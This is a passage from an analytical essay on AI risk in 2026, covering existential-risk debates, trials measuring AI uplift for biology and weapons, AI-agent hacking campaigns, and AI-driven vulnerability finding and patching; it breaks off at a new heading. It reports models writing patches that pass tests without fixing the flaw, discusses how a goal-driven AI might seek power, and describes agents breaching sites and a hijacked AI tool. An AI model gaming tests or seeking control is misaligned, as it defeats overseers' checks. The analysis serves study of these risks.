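The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan accept that morality evolved in small groups but doubt that it has to stay limited to them. They think hostility to outsiders appears when people face disease, scarcity or attack and fades when they feel safe, much as some species of water flea grow armour only if they detect chemicals from a predator. If so, societies can widen people's moral concern by making their lives more secure. They can also use laws to make people treat strangers as equals, whatever they feel. Sparrow agrees that changing the incentives that reward selfish and short-term behaviour would achieve more than any drug.

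Persson and Savulescu reply that favouritism towards family and friends thrives even in palaces, where nobody is short of food. They also ask where the better institutions will come from, since in a democracy voters must first elect politicians who propose them. Negotiators have discussed agreements on climate change and global poverty for decades, but countries have not carried them out on the scale required.

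This reply is stronger for climate change than for malicious uses of AI. Cutting emissions requires voters to make sacrifices for strangers and future generations. Checking who orders dangerous DNA requires almost no sacrifice from most voters and protects their own children, so even voters who care only about themselves and their families have reason to support it. Numbness to numbers is still an obstacle, because the victims of an attack that has not happened are only statistics, and voters may care much more after the first disaster.

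Such checks can also fail across borders. A government can fine a company that skips a safety test, but no authority can reliably do the same to a powerful state. Cooperation between rival countries therefore depends more on trust and inspection, which are scarce between the strongest rivals.

### Essays from autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The fear that AI could cause human extinction, long familiar inside AI companies, became mainstream news. Several writers responded that the public was worrying about the wrong thing.

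In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a VentureBeat essay, technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) doubts that a powerful AI would choose to exterminate humanity. He sees a much higher risk that people will train AI for destructive missions and send it against other people. Franzen is optimistic about AI, but he also supports domestic and international political solutions and cooperation between companies on AI security.

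Nicholas Grossman is more critical of AI in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Liberal Currents, 2026), arguing that many of its harms come from people who overrate it. He says the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He also cites testimony from Israeli officers who felt morally absolved of killing civilians because they believed the machine had made the choice.

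These examples don't fully fit the picture of an obedient AI used by someone who wants to do harm. The system can be wrong, and the person can trust it because doing so is easy or relieves guilt. But the examples support Grossman's broader point that people remain responsible. An army could require a named officer to check each target and answer for it, which would make it harder to blame the machine. Grossman believes society already has proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that talk of apocalypse helps opponents of those methods by distracting from them.

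In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. In his account, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions other people can't understand, and they present technical progress as inevitable. Journalists then assume that those who build AI must know best. He thinks the proper response is to challenge this framing rather than argue about probabilities.

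The assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI deserve scrutiny. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for these assumptions, and describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested. But a contested claim may still be true, and showing who benefits from a story doesn't show that it is false. Philip Ball himself mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

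In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan more carefully separates the claim that certain people deserve trust as guardians of AI from the claim that AI is very likely to kill everybody. He judges the first on those people's record and the second on its merits, and rejects both. He worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking of old infrastructure, and about a few companies using fear to shut others out of the technology. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik argues, much as Franzen does, that readers should worry about the humans behind the bots.

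### Whether a powerful AI would value humanity

Franzen's reassurance assumes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value its continued existence. The standard reply is that intelligence, in the sense of skill at finding ways to reach a goal, can serve almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a chess program set to lose as quickly as possible must look ahead just as well as one set to win.

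The moral enhancement debate supports the reply. Harris disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about a great deal, but all three agree that people often know what is right and fail to do it. An AI could likewise fully understand why people value their lives, and even explain it movingly, without being inclined to protect those lives.

Franzen argues that a powerful AI would not exterminate humanity deliberately, which leaves open whether it might do so as a side effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI, wrote in a line quoted by Arc magazine, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." His point is that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

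AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes how such a conflict might develop. An AI whose only goal was to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well for a time, but once it had enough influence, it could pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed society. Control over resources and people helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals could all have a reason to seek it. AI Impacts also points out that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI a specific goal.

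But the orthogonality thesis shows only that a brilliant AI could be indifferent to people, not that it probably would be. Developers train models on human writing and then reward behaviour they approve of, which may well instil some concern for people. That concern would come from the training, not from intelligence itself. Franzen's premise then depends on companies training their models well, which is what the pessimists doubt. Even an AI that wanted humanity to survive might give people no say in how they lived.

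Franzen's fear that people will use AI to kill is also in tension with his reassurance that a powerful AI would be safe because it values humanity. The first requires AI to obey people, while the second requires it to be willing to refuse. Both could be true if weaker systems obey and much stronger ones develop their own humane judgement. But that judgement would have to develop before the systems became strong enough to do fatal damage, and greater ability alone gives no reason to expect it in time.

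His second argument, which doesn't depend on the premise, is that if one AI threatened humanity, people could fight back with other tools, including comparably powerful AI systems on their side. This is plausible if somebody has managed to build such systems. But companies that train their models in similar ways may also give them similar flaws, so the defending systems could fail together.

### Whether rules can make up for character

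If human nature stays roughly the same, institutions have to work with people as they are, and they already do. Persson and Savulescu note that pilots, doctors and chefs are responsible for hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing that position. They also cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's calculation that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed the same share of people as those of a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. Inherited human nature can hardly explain so large a difference, so customs and institutions probably explain much of it. Persson and Savulescu respond that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could end life on Earth.

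Changing people would almost certainly take longer than changing rules. Even if scientists had a safe genetic enhancement today, children born with it would not be adults for nearly 20 years. The smallpox campaign and the spread of workers' compensation across American states each took about ten years. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* proposes using AI to help people make moral decisions instead of altering their biology. AI advice could spread much faster, since more than a billion people already use AI. But advice improves judgement more than motivation, and a person who wants to commit mass murder is unlikely to seek moral advice.

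A constant human nature does make one part of the law easier to keep up to date. Laws against murder and fraud concern what people intend and do, so they apply whether someone uses AI, a gun or a letter. Rules about dangerous tools, such as lists of restricted materials or thresholds of computing power, need revising whenever the tools change. Murder laws deter people who fear prison but do little to stop someone who is willing to die, so protection against the most destructive attackers depends heavily on the rules about tools, which go out of date fastest.

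## How much AI adds to what one person can do

The four views disagree first about how much AI adds to what a person could already do. If it adds little more than a search engine does, there is less reason to fear malicious loners or to expect billion-dollar companies run by one person. Researchers call the amount AI adds "uplift", meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the other tools available. Safety researchers mostly use the word for dangerous abilities, but according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), people who study human performance use it for any measurable gain from AI.

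### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers usually measure how much AI helps by running an experiment similar to a drug trial. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to use either AI or ordinary tools, usually a search engine. Everyone attempts the same task, and judges score the results without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more able to begin with, and blind scoring prevents the judges' expectations from affecting the scores.

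*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team used a version of this design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants, who had little training in the relevant science, planned an attack with a search engine. Others used an AI model, and a third group planned without the model on one day and revised their plan with it on another. The last group tested whether AI helps people improve an existing plan. Specialists scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They sometimes rated the AI-assisted instructions as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can produce impressive instructions without adding much if people could have found the same information elsewhere or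 can't use it.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, instead of with the internet alone. It was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds to the danger, but it could make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose a novice has a 5 per cent chance of completing some task with the internet alone, 15 per cent with an existing model and 17 per cent with a new one. The new model's uplift is 12 percentage points compared with the internet, but only 2 compared with the existing model. A series of releases could each add only a little and together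 add a great deal.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI can replace practical training comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI.

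Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants were given the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the programs that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Two coordinators collected and mixed everyone's samples so that the staff who assessed them did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people with AI and five with just the internet completed the three core tasks. In growing cells, 69 per cent of AI users succeeded compared with 55 per cent of internet users, though chance could explain the difference. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more AI users than internet users succeeded. In an analysis designed after the results came in, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical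 one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect, because if the models of mid-2025 had turned novices into competent virologists, far more than four of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished.

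Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

Hand skills may have been less of an obstacle than the original count suggested. By that count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials for one of the tasks, and only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed it. A later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 began the practical work with materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 12 in 29,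 or 41 per cent.

Bad advice was part of the reason. The models of 2025 often gave wrong answers at this planning stage, especially to badly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because the 29 who started correctly may have been more careful workers. Even so, it suggests that the same trial with today's models would show a larger uplift.

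### Why a test, a trial and a real attempt can disagree

Anthropic estimated in mid-2025 that AI could double or triple the chance of success, a larger effect than Active Site found. According to Amodei, this estimate led the company to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Active Site's range of 0.7 to 2.6 is compatible with a doubling but hardly with a tripling. Its participants could use Claude Opus 4 too, so a newer model does not explain the difference. The choice of measure also matters. Active Site counted samples that worked. According to Hong and colleagues, most earlier public studies instead tested people on planning and finding information.

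Written tests show the largest gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did exercises on a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate because it compares the odds of a correct answer.

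| What the researchers measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to difficult biology questions and exercises | about 5% | over 17% |
| Novices who succeeded at growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Novices who completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A test question contains the information needed to answer it, and an expert has usually worded it. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also warns that existing tests may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of everyday laboratory work.

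A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to find the equipment, order the materials without arousing suspicion and join the steps together. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask a friend for help, all of which the trial's rules forbade. Amodei notes that only some AI companies run programs that block dangerous answers. Anybody with an open-weight model can run it without them. In a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the trial says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what would happen in the world.

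How much AI improves one stage of a task is a poor guide to the chance of overall success. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of writing a sound plan from 20 to 50 per cent, and someone with a sound plan has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying it out. The chance of overall success rises two and a half times, from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, but 995 out of 1,000 attempts still fail. If AI also raised the chance of carrying out the plan from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, overall success would reach 5 per cent. The practical stages therefore matter most, and they are also the hardest to test.

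Forecasters treat laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, a serious increase but far less than fivefold. Before they knew the result of Active Site's trial, they expected 12 per cent of its internet group and 27 per cent of its AI group to complete the core tasks, and both figures were too high.

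The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Companies launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running. A trial takes many weeks, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR's author therefore suggests running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies can run on each model. The author considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some written tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would have grown sixteenfold between August 2025 and December 2026. People's manual skills do not improve that fast, but the quality of AI advice might, and Rodriguez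 and colleagues' findings suggest that the quality of advice limited novices more than the first analysis implied. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

### One hacker and more than a hundred companies

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, and the evidence of how much AI helps hackers comes from crimes. *Inside Cairn* (October 2026), by Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, describes more than 20 control panels for Cairn, a free platform that coordinates AI agents. A user gives Cairn a target and an objective, and the agents investigate the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in. The panels' operators had left them open to the internet by mistake, so Fagerland could watch the agents work.

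The busiest operator was a Chinese-speaking hacker whose instructions were under 100 characters long. According to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, the hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and got into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The agents ran on China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Fagerland estimated the total cost at about $5,000.

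That is roughly $50 for each company breached and $4 for each site tried. A successful break-in typically took the agents 23 hours, so 100 of them come to 2,300 hours, more than a year of 40-hour weeks, not counting the failures. A skilled human might have needed fewer hours for each site but could not have worked on hundreds at once, and a gang large enough to do so would have cost far more than $5,000.

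The agents' work was also skilled. In one case they found no flaws in a large company's main application, then searched for other systems connected to it and, after hours of trial and error, discovered a subtle flaw in a control panel. "It's not script kiddie stuff," said Fagerland, using the hackers' term for beginners who run other people's programs.

This case has no comparison group, so nobody knows what the hacker could have done without AI. The number of breaches may also exaggerate the harm. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the breach affected a separate site that held only product support information. Other cases did more damage. In September the security firm Gambit documented agent-led break-ins at 25 companies, in which thieves took at least 600,000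 credit card records. Fagerland could see only operators who had exposed their own panels, so more careful ones may have gone unnoticed.

Dean Ball told his Harvard audience that he expects such incidents to grow in "severity, scale, and speed", according to The Harvard Crimson. The rise reported in Euronews' *Norway says 'successful' cyberattacks have tripled in last six months* (2026) may already reflect this trend, but a count of attacks alone cannot show how many AI made possible.

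### The Binance theft

In the largest theft of the autumn, on about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group for the theft, and that the group moved the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. American officials have linked the same group to earlier thefts that raised money for the North Korean government. Early on, Binance investigated an engineer's compromised laptop, according to *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe).

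A Futurism report on Binance's investigation of the hack (November 2026) describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking was the only new element and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI.

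AI made the hacker with $5,000 far more productive, and agents multiplied the number of ordinary break-ins. But the Binance theft, the most valuable break-in, took people who could keep up a false identity for months and launder billions afterwards. A patient, state-backed organisation can still do that, and a lone operator probably can't. The theft also shows that an institution can add to an attacker's power by adopting AI itself, because a tool with wide access to a company's systems is useful to whoever controls it.

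### Ciphers and very small companies

The clearest peaceful gains come in tasks where, as in hacking, the person can tell at once whether an attempt worked. In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

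There was no control group here either, but the long period in which the ciphers went unsolved is a fair substitute. Some may have gone unsolved only because few people had tried them, but that can hardly explain why most of a public list was solved in about a month. An amateur can reject bad suggestions without being an expert in codes, because a wrong key usually produces nonsense instead of a readable letter. Active Site's novices couldn't check suggestions so easily, because a wrong choice of materials looked much like a right one until days of work had failed.

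AI's contribution to very small companies is harder to assess. The tiny teams with large revenues in Amodei's June essay exist, and AI plausibly helped them, since much of the work young companies used to hire people for, such as programming, translation and answering customers, is done on a computer, and the founder can check a good deal of it quickly. But these companies were chosen because they succeeded. If 100,000 founders used the same tools and ten became rich, we would learn little from those ten about what AI adds for a typical founder. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar founders who lacked the tools, or with the same kind of company before the tools existed.

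A company's employee count also leaves out many of the people it depends on. A firm with three employees may rent its AI model, computing power and payment system from companies that employ thousands. Its founders have gained a real ability to produce, but their suppliers set the terms on which they can use it.

For now, founders also need to check the work AI does on long tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reviews tests in which AI agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts when both had little time but lost when both had a lot. It also cites a 2026 study of older models that found untested claims in about half of the agents' recorded reasoning. Newer models can work for much longer, so an undetected early mistake does more damage.

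### Whether novices or experts gain most

Who gains most from AI depends on whether the gain is relative or absolute. A novice whose success rate rises from 5 to 17 per cent has more than tripled it, while an expert who goes from 50 to 75 per cent has increased it by only half. But the expert has gained 25 percentage points and the novice 12. For both danger and productivity, the level a person reaches usually matters more than the ratio, and the novice still fails about five times out of six.

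Some evidence on how AI affects people's work comes from teaching. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched over 800 papers about AI and schools and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In that research, teachers who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time planning, and their lessons were no worse. AI that gives human tutors feedback could be particularly effective for those with less experience or lower ratings, which would narrow the gap between weaker and stronger tutors.

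Doing better work with AI does not always mean learning more. Students do better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they have AI, but Fesler and colleagues found mixed results once it is taken away. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at an American university. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which for a student in the middle of the class is like falling from 50th to about 64th out of 100. Students with the tutor also took part much less in the course's online activities. The estimated losses were greater for students whose parents had not been to university.

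In Active Site's trial, neither earlier biology experience nor earlier use of AI clearly changed how much people benefited. Nearly all participants were beginners, though, so the trial provides little evidence about experts. The METR paper calls for trials of expert teams, because such teams might use AI for more dangerous work than a novice could attempt. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also have the obvious advantage of being able to recognise bad advice. AI may therefore let more people do ordinary work and extend what the most skilled can do, while leaving beginners stuck on difficult tasks that give them little feedback.

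### Which kinds of power have grown most

AI has added most to what a person can do entirely on a computer, where an attempt takes little effort and the result is easy to check. Examples include breaking into ordinary websites, writing software and solving ciphers. The power to make claims probably belongs in this group, because a person can draft another objection in minutes, although they often don't learn for months whether it was any good. The evidence for a large increase in the power to kill is much weaker. Novices using mid-2025 models made somewhat better progress in the laboratory but almost never completed the whole sequence. Better advice has since removed some of the obstacles they faced, so their poor results are not a good reason to expect the same in 2027.

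This supports the pessimists' case about malicious individuals more for cyberattacks than for biology, though their argument about millions of deaths is mainly about biology. It also strengthens the objection that slow adoption of AI holds organisations back more than it does attackers.

Organisations can buy the same tools and have more money to spend on them. Some have gained a great deal, such as the leading AI companies, whose programmers can test AI-written code immediately. But many institutions cannot tolerate as many errors as a hacker can. The hacking campaign was well worth the money even though the agents failed at about eleven sites out of twelve. A council with that error rate would face appeals against most of its decisions, and a hospital could not operate at all. An institution that must be right nearly every time has to pay people to check what AI produces, which uses up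 part of the gain. Liu and colleagues' university trial suggests that an institution can even lose by adding AI to a routine that already worked.

The difference is smallest where an organisation can check results as cheaply as an individual can. A company that uses AI agents to attack its own websites finds the same weaknesses a hacker would, at a similar cost. But the company must also pay to repair them.

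## Finding and fixing software flaws in 2026

A company that uses AI to find a flaw in its own software stays exposed until it repairs the flaw and its customers install the repair. Software security is the best-measured case of institutions responding to an ability that AI gives individuals. Researchers give each publicly reported flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, software companies count their repairs, and security agencies list the flaws that attackers have used. Biological attacks are too rare for comparable figures.

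### From discovery to repair

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things its makers never intended, such as read private files or take over the machine. Researchers who find one usually tell the people responsible for the software privately and give them time to write a fix, called a patch, before publishing the details. Anthropic allows 90 days, which can be extended by 14, according to the security company VulnCheck.

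| Step | Who is responsible | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, software companies and AI companies | Searching the code, which AI now does quickly |
| Checking and reporting | The finder, sometimes with an outside security firm | Reproducing the flaw and judging how serious it is |
| Patching | The company that sells the software, or the maintainers of an open-source project, many of them volunteers | Repairing the cause without breaking anything else |
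| Installing | Whoever runs the software | Testing the patch alongside other programs and restarting machines |

An attack can come at any step. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists. Publishing a patch creates another danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the mistake, and attack anyone who has not updated. Google reported in November that criminals now use AI for this, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

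Faster attackers can undo the benefit of patching even if defenders work as quickly as before. Suppose that each week, owners update half of the computers that are still vulnerable. If attackers need 60 days to turn a patch into an attack, only about 0.3 per cent of the computers are still vulnerable when they strike, compared with 82 per cent if they need two days. The Estonian cyber strategy reports that the time attackers need has fallen by about this much.

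### A head start for defenders

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is unusually good at finding software flaws. Techzine reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), which began on 7 April, the company gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic, rather than a government, restricted the release, in a deliberate attempt to create an adaptation buffer. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. In October, the company introduced three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

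Within seven weeks, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than how fast they could find them.

Some partners patched quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148. Microsoft, which also used Mythos, warned that its updates would keep growing. In late 2025 it was fixing around 100 flaws a month. In *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes*, the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reported that this rose to nearly 200 in June and over 570 in July. The monthly total then went much higher.

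| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed | Flaws attackers were already using |
|---|---|---|
| August | 398 | 1 |
| September | 974 | 2 |
| October | more than 1,400 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 1 |

*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any full year before 2026. The number of fixes more than tripled between August and October, while the number of zero-days stayed at one or two a month. This is the best evidence that the head start helped, since Microsoft seems to have found most of these flaws before attackers did. However, the zero-day count includes only attacks that somebody noticed and that came before the patch.

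Microsoft's speed also creates work for its customers. Corporate security teams often test each update before installing it, and Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, reported in September that many were already struggling. By mid-October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of exploited flaws, so one security executive advised companies to patch those first. This saves a lot of effort, but CISA lists a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack, so the advice can't protect the first victims.

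### The October disclosures

The most serious disclosure of the autumn concerned PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released an emergency update for two flaws that let an attacker take full control of a server. The security company Wiz, one of several organisations credited with the discovery, said that the underlying mistakes were decades old. Proving that an attacker could exploit the flaws took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" (quoted in Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*), but AI made those steps much easier.

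Before anyone published the flaws, Wiz, OpenAI and the security start-up Calif worked with the PHP team to measure the problem and check the patches. At 3.02 a.m. universal time, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, set up rules to block the attacks, so websites behind it had some protection even if their owners were asleep. Scribner (2026) writes in *Black October* that attackers were already exploiting the flaws that day, and that governments and companies around the world took websites offline.

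A few organisations could prepare the defence in private because they controlled important parts of the web. But PHP also runs on millions of servers with separate owners, so nobody could install the patch for everyone. Wiz expected some owners to struggle with patching for a long time, as happened after researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a similarly widespread flaw, in 2021.

### The November outages

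Several large technology failures followed within a week. Microsoft's email and other workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on 16 November, and the next day Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported disruptions.

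The Trump administration said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, although the timing had led people to suspect a common cause. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not responsible. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan a software bug. Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, but the administration's statement concerned only the outages.

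The NSA's outage had a clearer connection to AI. The agency said an internal classified network had gone offline during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after staff installed patches in response to the PHP alert. If Clayton is right, one of the world's most capable security agencies was still dealing with those patches almost four weeks after their release, and installing them interrupted its work.

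The risk of such failures grows with the number of patches. If, for example, each patch had a one-in-1,000 chance of disabling something important, an organisation that installed 100 in a month would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure, and one that installed 1,400 would have about a 75 per cent chance. Microsoft combines many fixes into one update and tests them together, so the real increase is probably smaller. But an organisation that skips its own tests to keep ahead of attackers accepts a greater risk of outages.

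### How much remains unrepaired

Anthropic also uses Claude to search open-source software, and publishes a count of what happens to each flaw it finds. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
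| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every step, since Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without an outside review. That still leaves more than 28,000 possible flaws that nobody outside the company has reviewed or received. In the six months to early October, reviewers worked through about 6,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that pace, the remaining 28,000 would take more than two years, even if Claude found nothing new. Cases are arriving faster than people can close them, as in the backlog formula.

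Maintainers have yet to fix the great majority of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, though counts of the fixes differ. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, covers a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more flaws that the company had reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4 per cent are fixed. Using Anthropic's own total of 629 patched flaws, the share is 12 per cent. The counts differ possibly because the ledger leaves out details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so some patched flaws may not yet be marked as fixed.

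The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in early summer that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws, or 6 per cent. If that count is comparable with Anthropic's November total, fixes have grown more than sixfold, but reported flaws that remain unfixed have tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of the later flaws were still within their 90-day limit, so a low share of fixed flaws does not by itself mean that maintainers had missed a deadline.

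The ledger also covers the part of the software world with the least money for repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of VulnCheck's criticism, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without appearing in the ledger. The 4 per cent figure would therefore be a poor estimate of how much Project Glasswing has fixed overall.

Reports that turn out to be wrong, unimportant or duplicated also take up time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws. The security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they reviewed, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that the company found in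 the autumn that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

Maintainers can also ask AI to write patches, but checking a patch is harder than proving that a flaw exists. One working attack proves the flaw, while a patch has to block every route to it without changing the rest of the program. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely succeeded, often blocking only some of the routes or adding code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Stronger models have appeared since, and six difficult flaws are a small sample, so the success rate may already be higher. OpenAI took a more cautious approach in June with *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which security engineers review AI's findings before maintainers see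 them and then help with the repairs.

### Whether attackers gained

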